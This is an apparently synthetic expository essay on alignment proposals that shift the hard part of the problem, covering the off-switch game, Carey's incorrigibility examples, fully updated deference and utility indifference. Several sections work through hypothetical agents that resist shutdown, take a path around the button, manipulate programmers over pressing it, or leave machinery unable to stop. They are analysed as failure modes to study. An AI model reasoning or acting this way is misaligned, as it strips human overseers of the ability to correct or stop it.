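# Alignment proposals that move the hard part of the problem instead of removing it

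## What does it mean for a proposal to move a difficulty instead of removing it?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and keep doing so as they become more capable than the people in charge of them. Engineers know much more about building machines that pursue a stated objective than about how to state one. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) sees "very little chance that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly" for systems that operate outside artificial settings such as the game of Go. He also warns that capable machines may take steps in advance to make sure they achieve the objective they have, whether or not it is what people want.

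An alignment proposal is a suggested way to close this gap, such as a training method, a rule for scoring outcomes, or a procedure in which one AI system checks another's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides building trustworthy systems into specification (defining what the system is for), design, and verification (checking that it works as specified). Work on one stage can easily depend on another that nobody has finished.

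The more formal proposals start from a desideratum, which is a property that the proposal is meant to guarantee, stated precisely enough to prove or test. For example, "people can expect to do at least as well with the machine running as with the machine idle" is precise enough once someone has defined "do well", but "the system should be safe" is too vague. Researchers then try to prove that the desideratum holds in a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.

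Researchers work in models partly because the machines that worry people most do not exist yet, or are too risky to learn from by trial and error. Another reason is that a model can show what a task consists of before anyone can carry it out. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every line of legal moves to the end of the game. No computer could run it, but it settled what the work of playing chess consists of. *Unbounded analysis*, an article from the alignment reference site Arbital, recounts that it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody can yet do what Shannon did for a machine that is good for people, even assuming unlimited computing power. A formal model also makes its author's proposal precise enough to criticise. When critics pointed out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's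 complete mathematical specification of an idealised reward-seeking agent, would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

Russell (2017) summarized the method on a conference slide: define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, aim for a theorem that the human is better off with the robot, then gradually move the framework towards reality. Every guarantee from such work has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds", and the proof gives no evidence that the assumptions hold.

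### The correct reward function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a numerical score to each possible outcome. An idealised agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the scores weighted by each outcome's probability. People who train AI systems more often talk about a reward function. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI counts reward functions, value functions, objective functions and loss functions all as utility functions or their equivalents.

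Suppose someone proposes an agent that maximises the correct reward function, which scores every outcome by how good it really is for people. The requirement is that people can expect to be no worse off than if the agent did nothing. The proof is short. Doing nothing is one of the agent's options, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected score. Since the score is the true value to people, whatever the agent picks is at least as good for them, in expectation, as doing nothing.

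The theorem is true for an agent of any intelligence, but it is worthless because the whole problem is specifying "the correct reward function". Anyone who could write that function down would already have done most of what the proposal was for.

The word "maximises" also hides an assumption, because nobody has shown how to train a powerful system so that it reliably pursues the function its designers chose. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that working out how to aim a general AI system at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. On his view, a reader who objects only to "correct" has missed the bigger assumption.

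A *given component* is anything a proposal uses but does not build or justify, such as the correct reward function here or a reliable human judge in other proposals. A proposal has a *moved difficulty* when it meets its desideratum only because a given component solves a problem about as hard as the original.

No serious researcher proposes this agent. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes Russell as saying that no one he knows of in alignment thinks there is a single universal set of human values to put into the machine. The natural reply to the example is therefore that the function need not be perfect, only close. How close? Take three plans with invented numbers:

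| Plan | True value to people | Score under the function the designers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary useful plan | 10 | 10 |
| A strange plan that only a very capable planner would find | −1,000 | 11 |

The error in the last row is a misspecification, an error in a model, reward function or prior that the system has no information about. A weak planner never finds the strange plan, so it chooses the useful one, and its designers see no gap between score and true value in any test they run. A stronger planner with the same reward function chooses the strange plan, because that plan scores 11 and the useful one scores 10.

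A version of the theorem holds even when the score is imperfect. Suppose the score is never off by more than 1 point on any plan the machine can find. The plan it chooses then has a true value of at least its score minus 1. That score is at least as high as the score for doing nothing, which is at least the true value of doing nothing minus 1. So people lose at most 2 points compared with an idle machine. This improves on requiring a perfect function, but the error bound must hold for every plan the machine can find. The set of such plans grows with the machine's ability, and the designers have to vouch for the score on plans they have never thought of.

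### Why real cases are harder to see

In actual proposals, the component taken as given is rarely labelled "correct", and often someone has already built part of it. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Recognising smiles was an engineering task on which people could make progress. In the 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine with this motive might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would tell faces apart better than any human and would not make that mistake.

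Yudkowsky replied that photographs of smiles and frowns do not determine which category the machine learns. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort those images into "smile" and "not smile" is 2 to the power of *that* number. A great many of these sortings agree on every training photograph but disagree about molecular faces. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises, which the proposal did not address.

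Part of this argument no longer holds. Modern networks do generalise from examples to categories that people recognise, so the number of possible categories does not by itself show that a machine will pick a wrong one. A present-day language model will answer no if asked whether molecular smiley faces are what people want. The narrower objection that remains is that Hibbard's plan required a machine both to recognise the intended category and to have it as its goal, and a machine may be able to do the first without the second.

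Readers overlook other given components because they look routine. A reward function, for example, appears as a single letter in almost every paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). That is fine when the letter stands for the score in a video game, but it can also stand for what is good for a whole population. Eckersley cites several impossibility theorems in ethics which appear to show that nobody can formally specify this without violating strong moral intuitions. *Unbounded analysis* illustrates the same problem with a programmer who writes a chess program around "the ideal goodness of each move". The programmer finishes the parts that read the user's moves and draw the board, uses random numbers for goodness as a stopgap, and discovers only on reaching the goodness module that they never had an account of how to compute it.

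The component can also be a person. Many schemes rely on a human to approve an action or pick the better of two answers. That human may not be able to do what the proof requires, which is easy to overlook because humans already exist. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. When an AI takes the human's place, the proposal depends on that AI being competent, and someone still has to check that it is.

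### The forms a moved difficulty takes

It is useful to separate three forms, because each calls for a different sort of evidence.

- The proposal uses a component that nobody knows how to build. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that can damage its own hardware, whose designer adds a term for the expected utility of all such damage and gives no way to calculate it.
- The proposal uses an idealised human. Russell's example in *If We Succeed* is a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational, watches someone lose at chess, and concludes that the player wanted to lose.
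- The proposal relies on a condition that holds in the model, or in early tests, but gives way once a capable optimiser pushes on it. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine behaves well for as long as pleasing its programmers is the only way it has of producing smiles.

When a proposal relies on a component that nobody can build, the question is whether anyone can write down a procedure for it, even one that would need an impossibly large computer. Psychology matters more when a proposal idealises the human. Russell concludes from the chess case that the machine must take account of how human minds actually work, including how people break large tasks into smaller ones, and working that out is a research programme of its own.

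Of the three kinds of condition, good test results are probably most misleading for those that fail under pressure.

In cryptography, a proof that a cipher is secure usually assumes an attacker who sees only messages. Real attackers have broken such ciphers by measuring how long a chip takes to run them or how much power it draws. The proofs were correct, but the attackers had no reason to keep to the proofs' assumptions, and a capable optimiser has no reason to either.

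### What a moved difficulty is not

A proposal that moves its difficulty fails in a different way from a false theorem. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a human operator was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. But he also claimed, wrongly, that one could prove mathematically that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. A reader who checks an argument like this step by step can hope to find the error. When a proposal has moved its difficulty, every step may be valid, and then checking the proof more carefully won't reveal the problem.

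Moving a difficulty into a component that nobody has built also differs from a failed experiment, because there is nothing to test. Yudkowsky retells a story about a failed experiment, which he says may never have happened. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. The Pentagon tested the network on its own pictures and found it no better than chance, because the tank photographs in the original set had all been taken on cloudy days.

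A disclosed limitation is harder to separate from a moved difficulty, because the same assumption can be both. In *If We Succeed* Russell describes assistance games, in which a robot has to maximise a human's reward function without knowing what it is. The robot starts from a prior, the probabilities it assigns to what the human might want before it sees any evidence, and updates them as it watches the human act. Russell reports that such a robot has non-negative value to humans "under certain assumptions" about that prior, and lists human irrationality and changing preferences among the unsolved problems. He deserves credit for disclosing these limits, but the disclosure doesn't settle how hard the assumptions about the prior are to satisfy. The proposal has made progress if a suitable prior is much easier to obtain than the correct reward function, but it has only moved the difficulty if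 the prior is about as hard to obtain.

### An old complaint, and when it is unfair

Alignment researchers have long made this complaint about one another. In 2008 Yudkowsky called the pattern "magical categories", simple little words that turn out to carry everything the AI is supposed to do. *Unbounded analysis* warns of "residual terms" into which an author packs whatever is confusing. In July 2022 Soares reviewed a range of current research proposals and argued that the field was neglecting what he considered a hard part of the problem. John Wentworth wrote the same year that proposals tend to "play a shell game with the Hard Part of the problem", shifting it from one black box to the next.

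The complaint is unfair when it amounts to "this rests on an assumption". All research rests on assumptions, including Wentworth's own preferred approach, and he lists them. An engineer who treats a steel beam as perfectly rigid is assuming something false, but she can calculate the forces, see that a real beam would bend only slightly under them, and trust the result. Shannon's assumption of unlimited computing power was much further from the truth, but his program was still a large step because it turned the question of what chess-playing is into the question of how to do it with limited computing power.

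So a critic has to show that the component a proposal takes as given is about as hard to supply as what the proposal was meant to deliver. Critics also get this wrong. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky illustrated his magical categories by mocking the idea of making a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. Language models trained on records of games have since learned to play passable chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network to evaluate positions.

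## Does a robot's uncertainty about human wishes make it accept being switched off?

A machine with almost any objective has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Assistance games may avoid this problem because the robot is unsure of the human's reward function, so it can treat her reaching for the switch as evidence that it has misjudged what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a theorem, and papers over the following decade have tested what the theorem depends on.

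### The off-switch game

The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an early form of assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from what they do. In the off-switch game the robot is considering a single action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

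- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility. A rational human approves the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The robot therefore avoids the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones if it waits for the human's decision, but risks the bad ones if it acts at once.

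Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is another form of the theorem of non-negative value of information. A decision-maker cannot expect to do worse by first looking at free, reliable information, and the human's response provides such information about whether U is above or below zero.

They measure the robot's incentive to wait by a quantity Δ, which is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

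Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes, and it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad (Theorem 1). If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational (Corollary 1), because the robot has nothing to learn from her and any chance of a mistaken order only lowers the expected value of waiting.

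The result depends on the human's choice tracking U. If only lightning could switch the robot off, waiting would yield U some of the time and 0 the rest, which on average is no better than choosing whichever of the two has the higher expected value.

In a remark after the proofs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly attribute the robot's deference to two assumptions: that the robot is uncertain about the human's preferences, and that the human is effective at choosing in line with them. They also warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", and leave misspecified models to future work.

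### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's objective is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is meeting it.

A small example with invented numbers shows where the robot stops waiting. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which is 10(2p − 1). If the robot waits, it gets +10 when the action is good and the human approves it, which has probability p(1 − e), and −10 when the action is bad and she approves it by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)e. The total comes to 10(p − e). So the robot waits rather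 than acts only while p is at most 1 − e. With a human who errs 5% of the time:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.5 | 8.0 | Waits |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Either |
| 0.97 | 9.2 | 9.4 | Bypasses the human |

The robot's calculation is the same wherever the 0.97 came from. If the figure is accurate, people are better off by 0.2 on average when the robot bypasses the human than when it waits. But suppose the figure comes from a bad prior, and actions of this kind are good only 30% of the time. Then people lose 4 on average when the robot bypasses the human, whereas they would have gained 2.5 if it had waited.

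The two given components, the human's reliability and the robot's prior, can also compensate for each other. The robot waits for a human who errs 1% of the time if its confidence is below 99%, and for a perfect human at any confidence short of certainty. The prior matters more when the human is less reliable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what a correct calculation from the evidence would give. Making it more doubtful than that lowers its value, and does so more steeply when the robot has many actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what people want does not know which action to propose. The loss is small in the example, where a robot that waits at 0.97 when it should have acted loses only 0.2, but the example has only one action and no penalty for asking.

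The original analysis of fallible humans assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that people err mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to remove both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They model a fallible human as someone who picks the worse of the two options with some probability. The robot's best move then depends only on five numbers: how likely the action is to be good, its average value when good and when bad, and how reliable the human is in each case. The invented example above is a special case of the formula in their proof (the version printed in the theorem contains an error).

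Their result is less general than they claim, though. Five numbers are enough only if the human's reliability does not vary with the size of the stakes. Someone who makes mistakes only on trivial choices does less damage than the averages imply, so the formula underestimates the value of asking her.

### Carey's sign error

In the example, the robot's number was wrong, but a more reliable human could still have led it to wait. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an error that no human order can correct.

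In Carey's game, the human's wishes depend on a parameter, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot knows only these odds, but the human knows θ and gives orders, which the robot treats as evidence from someone who chooses correctly at least 99% of the time. A safe option always yields 1. A risky option yields 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error when entering this formula, in which case the robot works with 2 + 52θ.

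A faulty robot values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human orders. Its formula implies that she should want the risky option for either value of θ, so it can only interpret an order to play safe as one of her rare mistakes. In 5% of cases, the formula is faulty and θ is 1. Each of those cases loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No play of the game can earn more than 2, so people lose on average however cleverly they give their orders.

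Suppose we add an off switch, so that the human can order the robot to shut down partway along the risky path. Shutting down yields 0, and the faulty formula still assigns 2 or 54 to carrying on, so the robot carries on and the 5% of disasters remain. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the robot has a positive reason to wait only if it thinks the action might be bad, and the faulty formula rules that out.

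Carey next has the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when ordered, without first evaluating the order. The human can now order the safe option and then, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, order it to shut down at the button. A working robot obeys the first order and earns 1, while the override stops a faulty one, which earns 0. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the game is once again worth playing.

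The override works only if the robot has to pass the button. When Carey adds a path to the risky outcome that bypasses the button, the faulty robot takes it, because avoiding the button is the only reliable way to avoid a shutdown, and the 5% of disasters return. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, since a working robot would then shut down too and nobody would benefit from it. A simple version of utility indifference, which sets the reward for shutdown equal to what the robot would otherwise expect, fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight gain.

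In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot does the human no harm on average by disobeying her, provided it has the correct beliefs about θ given the evidence. Carey replies that a robot with a faulty formula does not have these beliefs and will not acquire them by watching for longer.

Milli and colleagues had also proposed a safeguard called policy mixing. The robot obeys for a trial period, then checks how well its model has predicted the human's orders. If the model has done badly, the robot defers to the human permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software cannot tell two actions apart, one of which might be shutting down. It records the human as choosing the same action every time, so it scores its predictions as perfect. After the trial, it performs the wrong one of the two forever.

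These cases show that errors can defeat the guarantee, but Carey doesn't estimate how often real errors take these forms. He also chose numbers that make people lose on average. If the loss were 10 instead of 50, they would come out ahead. But the faulty robot would still ignore the shutdown order, which is the behaviour that matters for an off switch.

### One small module

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that works even when the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. It should not require the prior, the reward function and the robot's list of actions all to be free of critical errors. He adds that the module must be able to override the actions of the rest of the system, which must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and should have some small incentive to keep it.

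Carey's criterion makes clear that an off switch must not depend on the system's prior, reward function and available actions being specified correctly. Engineers can write and verify a module that watches for a shutdown command. It is harder to build a system that has no incentive to get rid of the module, even if all those specifications are wrong. Such a system is most of what people wanted from a solution to the shutdown problem, and Carey's example of the path round the button shows how easily a system fails to meet this condition. He thinks it "quite feasible" that someone could describe a suitable system within the CIRL framework, but he does not describe one.

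A defender of assistance games can reply that any method fails if somebody builds it wrongly. A sign error would ruin a conventional agent too, and Carey himself accepts that some part of a system has to work for its shutdown button to work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claimed that their theorem covered such errors. A robot also has to act alone sometimes to be useful, since nobody wants an assistant that asks for approval before every trivial step.

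I think this defence is right about usefulness but weak about safety. Methods differ a lot in how many parts must be right at once, and people need an off switch mainly when somebody has built something wrongly.

### A robot that can find out for itself

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U, the value of its proposed action to the human, only from the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, use those sources, and only then decide what to do.

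Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this worry into what they call the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), whose title refers to Russell's research centre in Berkeley, explains it with a robot that cannot tell whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off.

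Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three goals are equally likely. The robot scores 9 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one, while people left to themselves would score 4. Guessing is then worth 3 and accepting shutdown is worth 4, so the robot accepts. The more goals it considers possible, the worse its guesses are and the better shutdown looks. But the robot may also be able to resist shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal, which is worth close to 9.

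Designers can't avoid this problem by making the true goal impossible to discover. If human behaviour carried no evidence about that goal, the robot would have no reason to expect the people who switched it off to serve that goal well.

The robot's resistance harms people only if their true goal was not among its three candidates. If the goal was among them, the robot gives people more of what they want than they could have produced themselves, so by the terms of the game they are better off, even though they have lost control over the robot. If people wanted neither paperclips nor staples, the robot gathers all the available evidence, settles on whichever candidate fits best, and pursues it over their protests. The harmful form of fully updated deference is therefore a case of misspecification, like Carey's sign error. The argument also shows that a robot that is still uncertain already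 has a reason to resist if it expects to learn more later.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. An agent that treats its goal as settled has a reason to weaken human override, whatever the goal is. An uncertain agent has the opposite incentive only if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational enough. Clark counts an agent's confidence in its own competence as part of being settled. Studying people would not remove doubt about competence, since an agent might know exactly what they want and still have reason to doubt that it can deliver it.

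### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. The robot may then bypass the switch even if its prior is perfect and the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has some code for the job, which is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

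| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human has to answer without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an average of 1 over both versions. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asks only about modern code, which might crash the computer. This raises the average to 7/4, more than any other policy achieves.

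Garber and colleagues prove that the obvious remedies of giving the human more information, or the robot less, sometimes make the best robot defer less. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect. If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, however, always deferring is again among its best policies, which gives designers a reason to work on machines that report fully and honestly.

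The example is constructed so that the robot does what is best for the human when it bypasses her. This still harms oversight, because someone who sees a robot skip the off switch can no longer conclude that it is malfunctioning when a correctly built robot would sometimes do the same.

Garber and colleagues keep other simplifications, including a single round of play and questions that place no burden on the human. They report that Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game depend on asking being no burden. Overman and Bayati (2025) relax both simplifications in *The Oversight Game*, where an AI repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. They prove that when the AI gains by acting more independently, the human does not lose, provided that the two players' rewards share a particular mathematical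 structure and satisfy a condition on the burden of asking. They present these conditions as specifications for the designer to build into the interface. Somebody must still define safety violations and detect them reliably, which is a much narrower job than describing everything people want. The human in this game also cannot stop an AI that chooses not to ask.

### How hard is it to get the prior right?

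Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, bring the game closer to practical machine learning. In their version, the human sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, such as different amounts of butter in a risotto, and the robot infers her utility function from them. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, whereas robots that also kept some measure of their uncertainty deferred in some of the runs.

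The game assumes that all the players know the prior, which Benavoli and colleagues call unlikely in real applications. They leave to future work how far their results depend on it. They also note that a person's choices never fully determine her utility function, because many functions would lead to the same choices. Part of the robot's estimate of that function therefore has to come from what its designers assumed at the start.

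Assistance games have merits that do not depend on the off switch. Because the robot learns about the human while helping her, it has a reason to ask questions at useful moments. Until recently, it was unclear whether anyone could solve such games at scale. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for doing so in a Minecraft-like world with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, its game draws the human's goal from a predefined distribution, so someone still has to supply a suitable distribution for the wishes of real people.

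Russell thinks supplying a rule for learning human preferences is easier than writing down the correct reward function. In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, he responded to the charge that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level. Suppose someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number and receives a square-root algorithm with a proof that it is correct. By the critics' standard, he said, this would not count as progress, and neither would anything else in computer science. Yudkowsky conceded that a rule for learning all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that anyone knows such a rule or that having one would help with shutdown. He argued that nobody would need to switch off a robot whose rule was perfect, and that a robot with an imperfect rule would pursue whatever it had wrongly learned.

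Russell's comparison supports his point about the size of the task, since a short rule can replace a vast table of answers. It is less convincing as evidence that anyone could tell whether the rule was right. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but we have no independent way to calculate people's wishes and check a prior against them.

Yudkowsky's choice between a perfect rule and a useless one is also too stark. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) studied what happens when a machine infers someone's goals using a slightly wrong model of how people behave. They found that a small bias, if an adversary designs it, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, that error grows at most linearly with the error in the model. Where those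 assumptions hold, a more accurate model of human behavior leads to better inferences, so a designer can make progress without a perfect model.

So a good prior is probably easier to obtain than the correct reward function, and assistance games are progress towards machines that learn what people want. The case is much weaker for the off switch, because there the prior has to allow for the designers' particular mistake. If they could anticipate that mistake, they could usually correct it before turning the robot on.

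## Does making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button solve the shutdown problem?

Carey wanted a shutdown module that still works when the programmers have made mistakes elsewhere. Two years earlier, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* what an agent would have to want to leave such a module alone. They define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, or preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

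They think two obvious routes to this property fail. An agent penalised for deception would still look for ways to influence people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal, as in assistance games, fails if the programmers misspecify that uncertainty. For example, an agent told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

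Corrigibility as a whole is too vague to prove much about, so the paper focuses on the shutdown problem, which is small enough to analyse. The task is to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to control whether they press it. Soares and colleagues don't expect anyone to apply their formulas to a real machine.

### Three steps and five desiderata

The agent first takes an action, such as starting a project or building a helper. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent treats any observation in a set called Press as a press of the button. This set is the model's *button event*.

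The programmers also have two utility functions. The normal utility is their first attempt to describe what they want, and they don't trust it. The shutdown utility rewards shutting down properly. They need to combine the two into a single function that meets five desiderata:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
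3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build helpers and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the normal utility.

### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest combination gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programmers are 50% likely to press. Working normally is worth 10 if they don't. The agent could instead spend some effort on talking them out of it, which reduces the value of its work to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. Or it could frighten them, which also reduces the value of its work to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90%. The agent's expected score is then:

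| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Talk them out of pressing | Frighten them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent behaves well only if the reward lies between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can give up utility to make a press less likely, it will do so when the reward is low enough (Theorem 1), and if it can give up utility to make a press more likely, it will do so when the reward is high enough (Theorem 2). The safe range shrinks as the agent loses less utility through manipulation. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from about 9.78 to 10.03.

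Even a well-chosen reward for shutting down stops making the agent indifferent when its prospects change. If the agent wins the lottery, it expects more from continuing than from shutting down, so it has an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed. After a heavy loss, it prefers to shut down and collect the reward.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) is less worried about rewards that are too high, and defends building agents that want to shut down. An agent that can reach its own off switch will press it, and one that works out how to escape human control will shut down instead of harming anyone. This is most convincing when the switch is within reach, but Soares and colleagues were worried about an agent that can't reach it and so does harm until somebody presses it.

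The problem can also arise without fixed rewards. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

### The correction term

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had already proposed a way to keep the reward up to date. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagines an AI with uncertain motives and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility so that it expects the same score whether or not the explosives go off. The adjustment uses the AI's own expectations, so the programmers don't need to understand the AI's goals.

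Soares and colleagues put a version of this into their three-step model. Write N(a) for the normal utility that the agent expects after first action a, given that no press follows. Write S(a) for the shutdown utility that it expects, given that a press does follow. The agent receives its normal utility if there is no press. If there is a press, it receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

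f(a) = N(a) − S(a)

After a press, the agent therefore expects S(a) + N(a) − S(a), which is N(a). It also expects N(a) if there is no press. If p is the probability that action a leads to a press, the total is

(1 − p) · N(a) + p · N(a) = N(a)

and p has dropped out. The agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). In the example above, it values working normally at 10 and either kind of manipulation at 9.

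The correction depends only on the first action, so it doesn't change which second action is best. After a press, the agent maximises the shutdown utility and shuts down (Theorem 3). Before a press, it maximises N(a), exactly as an agent with only the normal utility would if it were sure that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5), though the indifferent agent doesn't hold this false belief.

### Managing the news

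Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

N is an average over the cases in which the button stays unpressed. If the agent only watches, heads and tails are equally common among those cases, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands on heads, so building the arm is worth 10.

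The agent therefore builds the arm. Half the time the coin lands on tails and the agent shuts down, but the correction term still credits it with 10. This gives the agent an incentive to cause a press, which the third desideratum forbids. If somebody had already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it, which violates the desideratum against preventing a press.

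The example with the coin and the arm is harmless, but the same reasoning applies to larger projects. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after every setback, so that the programmers shut it down in exactly those cases. If it expected people to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it would have a reason to change those people. Soares and colleagues compare this with what the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing an action because it would be a good sign, even though it doesn't improve anything.

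### An ability the agent will not pay for

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the other failure with a casino game. A player splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box she keeps. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. She should put all her money in the red box, because what she puts in the blue one makes no difference. In the same way, the correction term tops up the agent's score if the button is pressed.

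Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is writing software for the heavy machinery on a construction project. It could make the machinery come safely to a halt after a press, at the price of some extra work. Here are invented numbers for its choice:

| | Machinery obeys shutdown | Machinery ignores shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if there is no press, N | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility if there is a press, S | 0 | −1,000 |
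| Correction, N − S | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total the agent expects after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

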